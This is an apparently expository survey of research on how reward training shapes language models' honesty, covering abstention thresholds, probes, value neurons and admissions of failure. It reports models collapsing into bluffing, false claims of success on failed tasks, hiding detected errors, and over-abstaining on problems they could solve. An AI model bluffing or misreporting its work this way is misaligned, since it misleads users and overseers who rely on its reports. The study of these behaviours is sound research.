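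Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. The researchers could bracket the threshold from both sides in six of the combinations. Four of these brackets included 1, and the other two were just below it. Some were wide, such as the bracket from 0.95 to 2 for both code models.

They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with a reward for abstaining. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right.

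| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed | pr/b | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 97% and 99% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 97% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 94% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1% or less |

With the largest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under the reward rule, it should have kept answering those. Training seems to have shifted the model toward abstaining across all problems together instead of finding the best choice for each.

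Jha and colleagues' results fit the same comparison. If p is accuracy before training, Granite's ratio fell from 1.25 to 0.94 as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0, and at 0 Granite stopped answering most questions. Qwen's ratio was still 1.04 at the highest reward, and Qwen continued to answer most questions.

TruthRL fits the threshold less well. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 39% of its answers to CRAG questions right before training, a ratio of 0.78. Yet after training it still answered a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. A model that learns to tell easy questions from hard ones can apparently keep answering the easy ones even when its average success rate is too low. The algorithms also differed. Wei and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, while Bottman and Oblomkov only subtracted the mean and calculate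 that the division would move the threshold.

### How a checker can prevent collapse

In the mathematics run with a ratio of 0.94, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose past the required 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Below the threshold, each update makes bluffs more common, but training with a checker also improves the remaining attempts. If those attempts become good enough before they disappear, honesty recovers.

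To test this, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that gave every attempt the same chance of reward, equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery was no more likely to reward good attempts than bad ones.

On two-step puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered, ending at 68% to 85%, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the share of valid attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. This rise came mostly from the model getting better at solving the puzzles. In the training samples, attempts late in the run were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about 1 point of that came from the model choosing easier puzzles.

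Runs with the checker recovered only near the threshold. With the ratio at 0.93, one of two runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none did. For harder, three-step puzzles at 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction before the runs finished that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. None of the three recovered, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with almost zero for the lottery.

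### The early dip and the ceiling

In runs slightly above the threshold, the model often became less honest before it improved, because training also included correct programs. Reinforcing the right answer, CORRECT, on those programs makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct too.

Let h be the model's probability of answering BUGGY on a program. A GRPO group can push the verdict only if it contains both answers, so the strength of the push depends on h × (1 − h), which is largest when the model is undecided. Let W_buggy and W_correct be the sums of h × (1 − h) over the two kinds of program, and let s be the effect of an update from a correct program on the verdict for a buggy one, relative to an update from another buggy program. Honesty rises at a given step if

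W_buggy × (pr − b) − s × W_correct × b > 0

where p now gives more weight to programs on which the model is undecided. Dividing by W_buggy × b gives

pr / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × W_correct / W_buggy

For the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, s was 0.89 and W_correct / W_buggy was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, pr/b had to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. As the model becomes certain about correct programs, W_correct shrinks and the threshold falls towards 1.

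A value of s near 1 means that an update moves the verdict on both kinds of program almost equally. Schulman's argument depends on this kind of carry-over, but the experiment measured it for verdicts on code, not for factual questions.

The carry-over also works in the other direction. If the reward for counterexamples is high enough, updates from buggy programs make the model call correct programs buggy. The measurements put this ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. The table lists the results at the end of training, with the share of buggy programs called buggy first and the share of correct programs called correct second:

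| pr/b | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: buggy / correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% / 80% | 65% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
| 2 | 74% / 79% | 66% / 78% |
| 3 | 93% / 45% | 87% / 52% |

With the reward for the honest answer at 1.25, Qwen's honesty fell to zero before it began to recover, and both models were still improving when training ended. At 3, both found more bugs, but the higher reward made them much worse at judging correct programs, and they rejected about half of them.

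Removing correct programs from training confirmed both effects. With the ratio at 1.25, Qwen called 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30, it also called every correct program buggy. Each code result comes from a single run, so the exact percentages could vary.

The researchers then tried starting with a generous reward and reducing it later. They first trained the model for three-step puzzles with a reward given only for valid proofs, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward for which the ratio was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. Honesty ended at 78% to 82% in three runs, compared with 20% to 47% without the first phase. A demanding reward can therefore be safe for a model that has already improved, even if it would make a weaker one collapse.

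### What remains in a collapsed model

A collapsed model might no longer distinguish the two kinds of puzzle internally, or the difference might only be missing from its answers. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it separated derivable from underivable statements with 99% accuracy on the two-step puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

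After training, the probe still correctly ranked a random pair of one derivable and one underivable statement 92% to 99% of the time. But training had shifted the scores of underivable statements so far that, with the original cut-off, the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, as the models did in their own answers.

This is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing. The probe shows that the information is still there, but not that the model uses it when it answers. A similar gap exists without this kind of training. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often answer questions despite internal signs that the questions are unanswerable.

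## What models represent about their own success and failure

A model that says "I don't know" at the right moments seems to be aware of when it is likely to fail. It is tempting to credit reward training with this awareness, because its updates depend on how each answer turned out, while imitation training only supplies text to copy. But "awareness" can mean several things here, even leaving consciousness aside:

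| Claim | Does training aim at it directly? |
|---|---|
| The critic predicts the outcome | Yes, in PPO |
| The policy's own activations contain such a prediction | Only if the critic and the policy share a network |
| The policy acts on the prediction | Only indirectly, where doing so earns more reward |
| The policy can report the prediction in words | Only if the reward depends on the report |

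Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, including its hidden states.

Even in PPO, the critic's predictions may be poor, and the policy never receives them as input. The value-gradient hypothesis doesn't change this, because it describes the signal that reaches the weights during an update, not a prediction the model computes while it writes. If the critic and policy share a network, the critic's loss pushes the policy's hidden states to carry a prediction, but that loss doesn't make the policy use it.

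### Why reward training might build an estimate of success

An estimate of success is useful whenever the best next step depends on how things are going. Suppose a model has drafted a solution and can either hand it in or start again. Half of its drafts have a 90% chance of being right, and the other half have a 10% chance. Starting again succeeds 50% of the time. If the model always hands in its draft, it earns 0.5 on average, and if it always starts again, it also earns 0.5. If it starts again only after a weak draft, it earns

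0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Training can find this better policy through the advantages. After a weak draft, the chance of success is 50% if the model writes "Wait" and 10% if it hands in the draft, so "Wait" has a positive advantage. After a strong draft, its advantage is negative. The network can raise the probability of "Wait" in one case and lower it in the other only if its hidden states differ between them. The same is true of abstaining, which increases the expected reward only when the chance of a right answer is below a threshold.

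A policy can also improve a great deal without estimating its chance of success. Making "Canberra" more likely after "It is" increases reward whether or not the network computes that estimate. Even writing "Wait" at the right time could depend on a narrow cue, such as two intermediate results that don't match.

Imitation could also build the estimate. Pretraining text contains corrections, marked exam answers and arguments about bugs. A network that predicts where a writer will stop and say "that can't be right" has to detect some errors, so we should expect a pretrained model to carry some information about whether its own answers are right before any training on rewards.

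Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to look for an estimate of success inside a capable policy. If a policy is the best possible one under a reward that also encourages entropy, its probabilities satisfy

log P(token | prefix) = (Q(prefix, token) − V(prefix)) / τ

where τ sets how much entropy counts, and V is a version of the value that includes the entropy bonus. The policy's probabilities therefore reflect how good each token is. But they reflect only the difference between Q and V. If two next steps lead to success 90% and 80% of the time on an easy problem, and 20% and 10% of the time on a hard one, the ideal policy has the same probabilities on both. It could choose perfectly without representing which problem it is likely to solve. Xu and colleagues offer the formula as motivation and not as proof, so the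 question is one for experiments.

### Predictions in the activations

In a February 2026 paper, later revised, Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network as a probe to predict from a language model's hidden state whether the model's answer would be right. The probe's training resembled that of a critic with λ = 0, which fits each prediction to the next one.

Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. Each input, which they call a neuron, is one number in the hidden state. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. In a model whose hidden state has 3,584 numbers, 1% is about 36. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons". It is unsurprising that a few neurons can carry a prediction of success, since the prediction is a single number. Many of the other neurons could also carry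 copies of this information, so the result doesn't show that they lack it.

The main test came at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. The measure was AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model gets right than to a random one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over four models, on a mathematics test and a science test:

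| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.48 |

The value neurons did best overall, but only slightly better than the number of words in the question, which did better on both tests for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The comparison also somewhat favours the value neurons, because their score uses whichever number of neurons worked best. Much of the signal before the answer starts may therefore reflect how hard the question is. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

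A probe could also be detecting cues that any reader of the text would notice. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times for each token. Ouro's hidden states predicted whether an answer would be right before the model stated it, but a second language model, fine-tuned to judge the visible text, predicted this about as well. Ouro's activations therefore contain a prediction of correctness, but it could be based entirely on information available in the text.

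Xu and colleagues also trained a probe for surprise. They split each answer into paragraphs and sampled completions before and after each one to estimate how much it changed the chance of success. This change is the residual δ from PPO, with sampled values in place of a critic's. They kept only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3. They call the neurons that predicted these changes dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards, though they say the analogy doesn't establish a biological correspondence.

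The correlation between predicted and sampled changes averaged only 0.28 across layers, but the best layer was useful for choosing between possible next paragraphs. When the program generated four and kept the one the probe scored highest, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models. Choosing at random gave 66.1%, and choosing by the model's own estimate of whether each paragraph was correct gave 67.3%.

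### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons affect the model's performance by setting them to zero while it solved problems. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and scored 75.2% on MATH500. Each figure below is the model's accuracy after they zeroed 1% of the neurons in one layer. They found the "next-token neurons" the same way as the value neurons, but with a probe trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is a standard method for identifying the most important parts of a network.

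| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |

The value neurons clearly matter, but the drop doesn't show that the model was using them to estimate its chances of success. Zeroing any numbers that later layers rely on would also ruin its reasoning. If the model had only lost track of how it was doing, it would probably check its work at the wrong times rather than fail at nearly everything.

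Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected accuracy on two tests of factual recall, which rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that the neurons have a specific role. The result may also reflect that long answers are more fragile, since a small disturbance can cause an error at any of several hundred tokens, while a factual answer may need only a few tokens.

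Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and say they aren't conclusive causal evidence. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activations, an overlap that could explain the damage. However, they also tested four other kinds of unusually influential component, and the largest drop on MATH500 among these was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons in the same layer. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks without a clear reward, such as open-ended writing.

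### What was there before reward training

Value neurons also appeared in models that Xu and colleagues had not chosen for their reinforcement learning, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini. A more direct test used Qwen-2.5-7B and two models that other researchers had made from it with reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each and compared the top 1% of neurons. They measured the overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

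| Models compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Base model and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.283 |
| Base model and PPO-Zero | 0.290 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.236 |
| Two random sets | 0.005 |

An overlap of 0.283 means the two sets shared about 44% of their neurons. The reward-trained models shared no more neurons with each other than with the base model, so reinforcement learning evidently did not create these neurons. It might still have improved their predictions, which the overlap doesn't measure. The sets could also look alike because every probe tends to select neurons with large activations.

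*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) also compares training stages, but it is less relevant here because it probes for the state of a task, not for whether the model will succeed. Models were given a list of pairs, such as names and tasks, then some distracting text, and were asked which task went with one of the names. Probes read the correct pairing from the hidden state. In public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy rose most, from 0.787 to 0.953, during imitation training, and the later stages of DPO and reinforcement learning added little. In a related model with checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning, probe accuracy showed no trend. These comparisons are observational, since the checkpoints differ in training data as well as in method.

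Ravulapalli and Chadha also warn that when a probe finds the right answer in the hidden state but the model outputs the wrong one, the information wasn't necessarily lost on the way to the output. Suppose the model's logit for option A is always 0, and its logit for option B is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always picks A, even though its logit for B reveals which option is right.

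### Whether the policy acts on the estimate

To show that a model uses an estimate of success, researchers have to change the estimate and see whether behaviour changes to match. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, did this with Qwen3-8B. They started from 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They took the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, and subtracted the average hidden state before the dash from the average after it:

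value axis = mean hidden state after the rule is met − mean hidden state before

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the closer a hidden state lies to it, the higher the model's internal value. This direction might partly reflect position, since the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, but position wouldn't explain why the direction also worked on other tasks.

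On competition math problems, the internal value was lower in attempts that contained phrases like "Wait" or "Actually", and it fell sharply just before the model changed its approach. It was higher after correct code than after the same code with bugs or shuffled lines, although the difference was less clear for logical bugs.

Jiang and colleagues then added the axis to the hidden states while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less and say more often that its partial solution would succeed. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. High-value steering also made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was incorrect, so it doesn't simply make the model more agreeable. In programming tasks, high value led to shorter code with fewer comments, and low value led to long, rambling comments.

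This is better evidence than the zeroing experiments that the model acts on the estimate, because its behaviour changed in the predicted direction instead of breaking down. It doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, and training could raise the estimate without changing the chance of success. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model with DPO to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over other words. The preferred word had the highest internal value among the options in 21% of trials before training, roughly the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the researchers told some of these models to use the preferred word in variable names, the models wrote fewer comments, much as they did under high-value steering, although a critic would be wrong to predict more reward for code about grapefruit.

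Imitation, through supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics or multiple-choice science, also raised the internal value of reference answers along the axis. The value rose on new questions from the same benchmark, but not on a different mathematics benchmark. The model may have become more confident because it was better at the task or because it had learned that style of answer. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether pretraining or later training creates the axis.

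The most direct comparison of reward training and imitation comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained several language models to navigate a maze of symbols with no emotional associations, where some symbols earned a reward and others a punishment. The vectors they then extracted for rewarded and punished moves pointed in nearly opposite directions.

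Steering with the punishment vector on unrelated tasks produced negative self-reports, excessive backtracking, refusals and uncertainty, while steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues interpret the vectors as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They call this "functional welfare" and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

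The effects largely remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. The vectors also worked on models that had never trained on the maze. Reward training therefore seems to connect a new task to a representation the model already has, and imitation can make much the same connection.

A replication in progress, *functional wellbeing*, suggests that the model has to learn the task first. It measures the cosine between the two vectors in the later layers, which is −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, which mastered the maze, and +0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B, which did not.

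If a model already represents whether it knows something, reward training may teach it to use that information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze studied Qwen3-8B, which usually made things up when asked about invented researchers. kalomaze trained a single linear layer on the model's frozen hidden states to score its answers. The layer learned to give higher scores to answers that admitted not knowing invented people, and to score real answers about famous people above false denials. It ranked every pair in the dataset correctly, which shows that the hidden states separate the two cases when the text includes an answer.

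Reinforcement learning on this score then taught the model to question invented people while still answering about real ones. The first attempts used unbalanced prompts and a reward with no upper limit, and the model increasingly denied knowing real people. Balancing the prompts and aiming for the typical score of a preferred answer, instead of the highest possible one, fixed this. Here too, the reward determined whether information in the model affected its answer. This is a single informal experiment, but it fits the earlier finding that collapsed models gave false verdicts even though a probe could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

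### Confidence after imitation and after reward training

The probability a model gives to its answer can serve as a simple estimate of its chance of being right. In a calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on identical data. Imitation produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse.

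The two objectives explain why. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 70% of questions that look the same to the model, and let p be the probability it gives to "yes". Imitation training on the right answers maximises

0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.7. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

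which is highest when p is 1. Always saying "yes" earns the most reward, but the model's probability then no longer shows that it is wrong 30% of the time. Reward training can thus remove a signal of likely failure that imitation had preserved in the output. The hidden states might still contain it.

The DPO result is less informative about penalties on wrong answers, because the rejected answer was always an empty string for two of the tasks, school mathematics and factual questions. Training on those tasks never compared a right answer with a wrong one.

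### Whether models admit failure

A model may also detect an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. The models often reached the right answer without pointing out the mistake. They then repeated the false statement in another part of the conversation, for example as a user message or a stored memory. The rate at which models explicitly rejected it rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the statement appeared as a memory.

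Each combination had only 30 cases, and repeating the statement also draws attention to it. In a test with one of the models, setting the repeated statement apart from the surrounding text accounted for some of the increase, and labelling it as a memory added more. Still, the models could evidently detect many errors that they had not flagged in their own reasoning, so the lack of a flag is poor evidence that a model hasn't detected its failure.

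In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (September 2026) examined how reinforcement learning affects a model's admissions of failure. Their main task was the number game Countdown. They first used imitation to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit when it failed. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only success on the task, with no KL penalty, and repeated this training 20 times. They did the same with a second small model. They also trained a larger model, using instructions in the prompt to admit failure instead of demonstrations.

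| Model | Runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

Runs of the same small model ended with similar ability but differed widely in how honestly they reported failure. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, the models claimed success in 9% to 28% of their failures. Reinforcement learning did not consistently raise or lower the rate at which the models admitted failure. On average, they admitted 62.8% of failures after training, compared with 67.7% before, and ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below.

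Credit assignment suggests why, because once an attempt has failed, the reward is 0 whether the model admits it, stays silent or claims success. The exact advantage of admitting failure is therefore zero, and the direct updates to the closing words average to zero. Those words are still affected by noise and by spillover from right answers, which training reinforces and which never contain an admission. GRPO also penalises the admission along with the mistake whenever the group contains a right answer.

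Feng and colleagues tested this last effect by shielding the admission from the penalty. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-ups did not show that it reliably reduced the differences between runs, so penalties on the admission can't be the whole explanation.

Very small disturbances changed the result. When the researchers changed only how the program divided each batch for computation, which alters rounding but not the mathematics, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they restored one half-trained model ten times and continued training with different random samples. The admission rates ended between 11% and 88%.

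The same instability appeared in behaviour unrelated to failure. The researchers taught a model to write "Thanks for the question", with no rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Behaviour that the reward ignores can drift unless earlier training has tied it firmly to a cue.

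The drift is also weak evidence about what the models detected. In the main Countdown format, inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make them more consistent. A cue to start the report seemed to matter more than evidence of failure. Feng and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether a silent model missed its error or detected it without reporting it, and that other formats had a different weak point. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show such large differences between runs.

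A KL penalty applied only to failed answers in the correct format kept the models closer to their behavior after imitation training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it cut the standard deviation of the rate of admitting failure from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, but the model solved fewer problems. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings from 21% to 2%. Directly rewarding admissions of failure also worked in programming tasks, but only while the model still sometimes wrote them.
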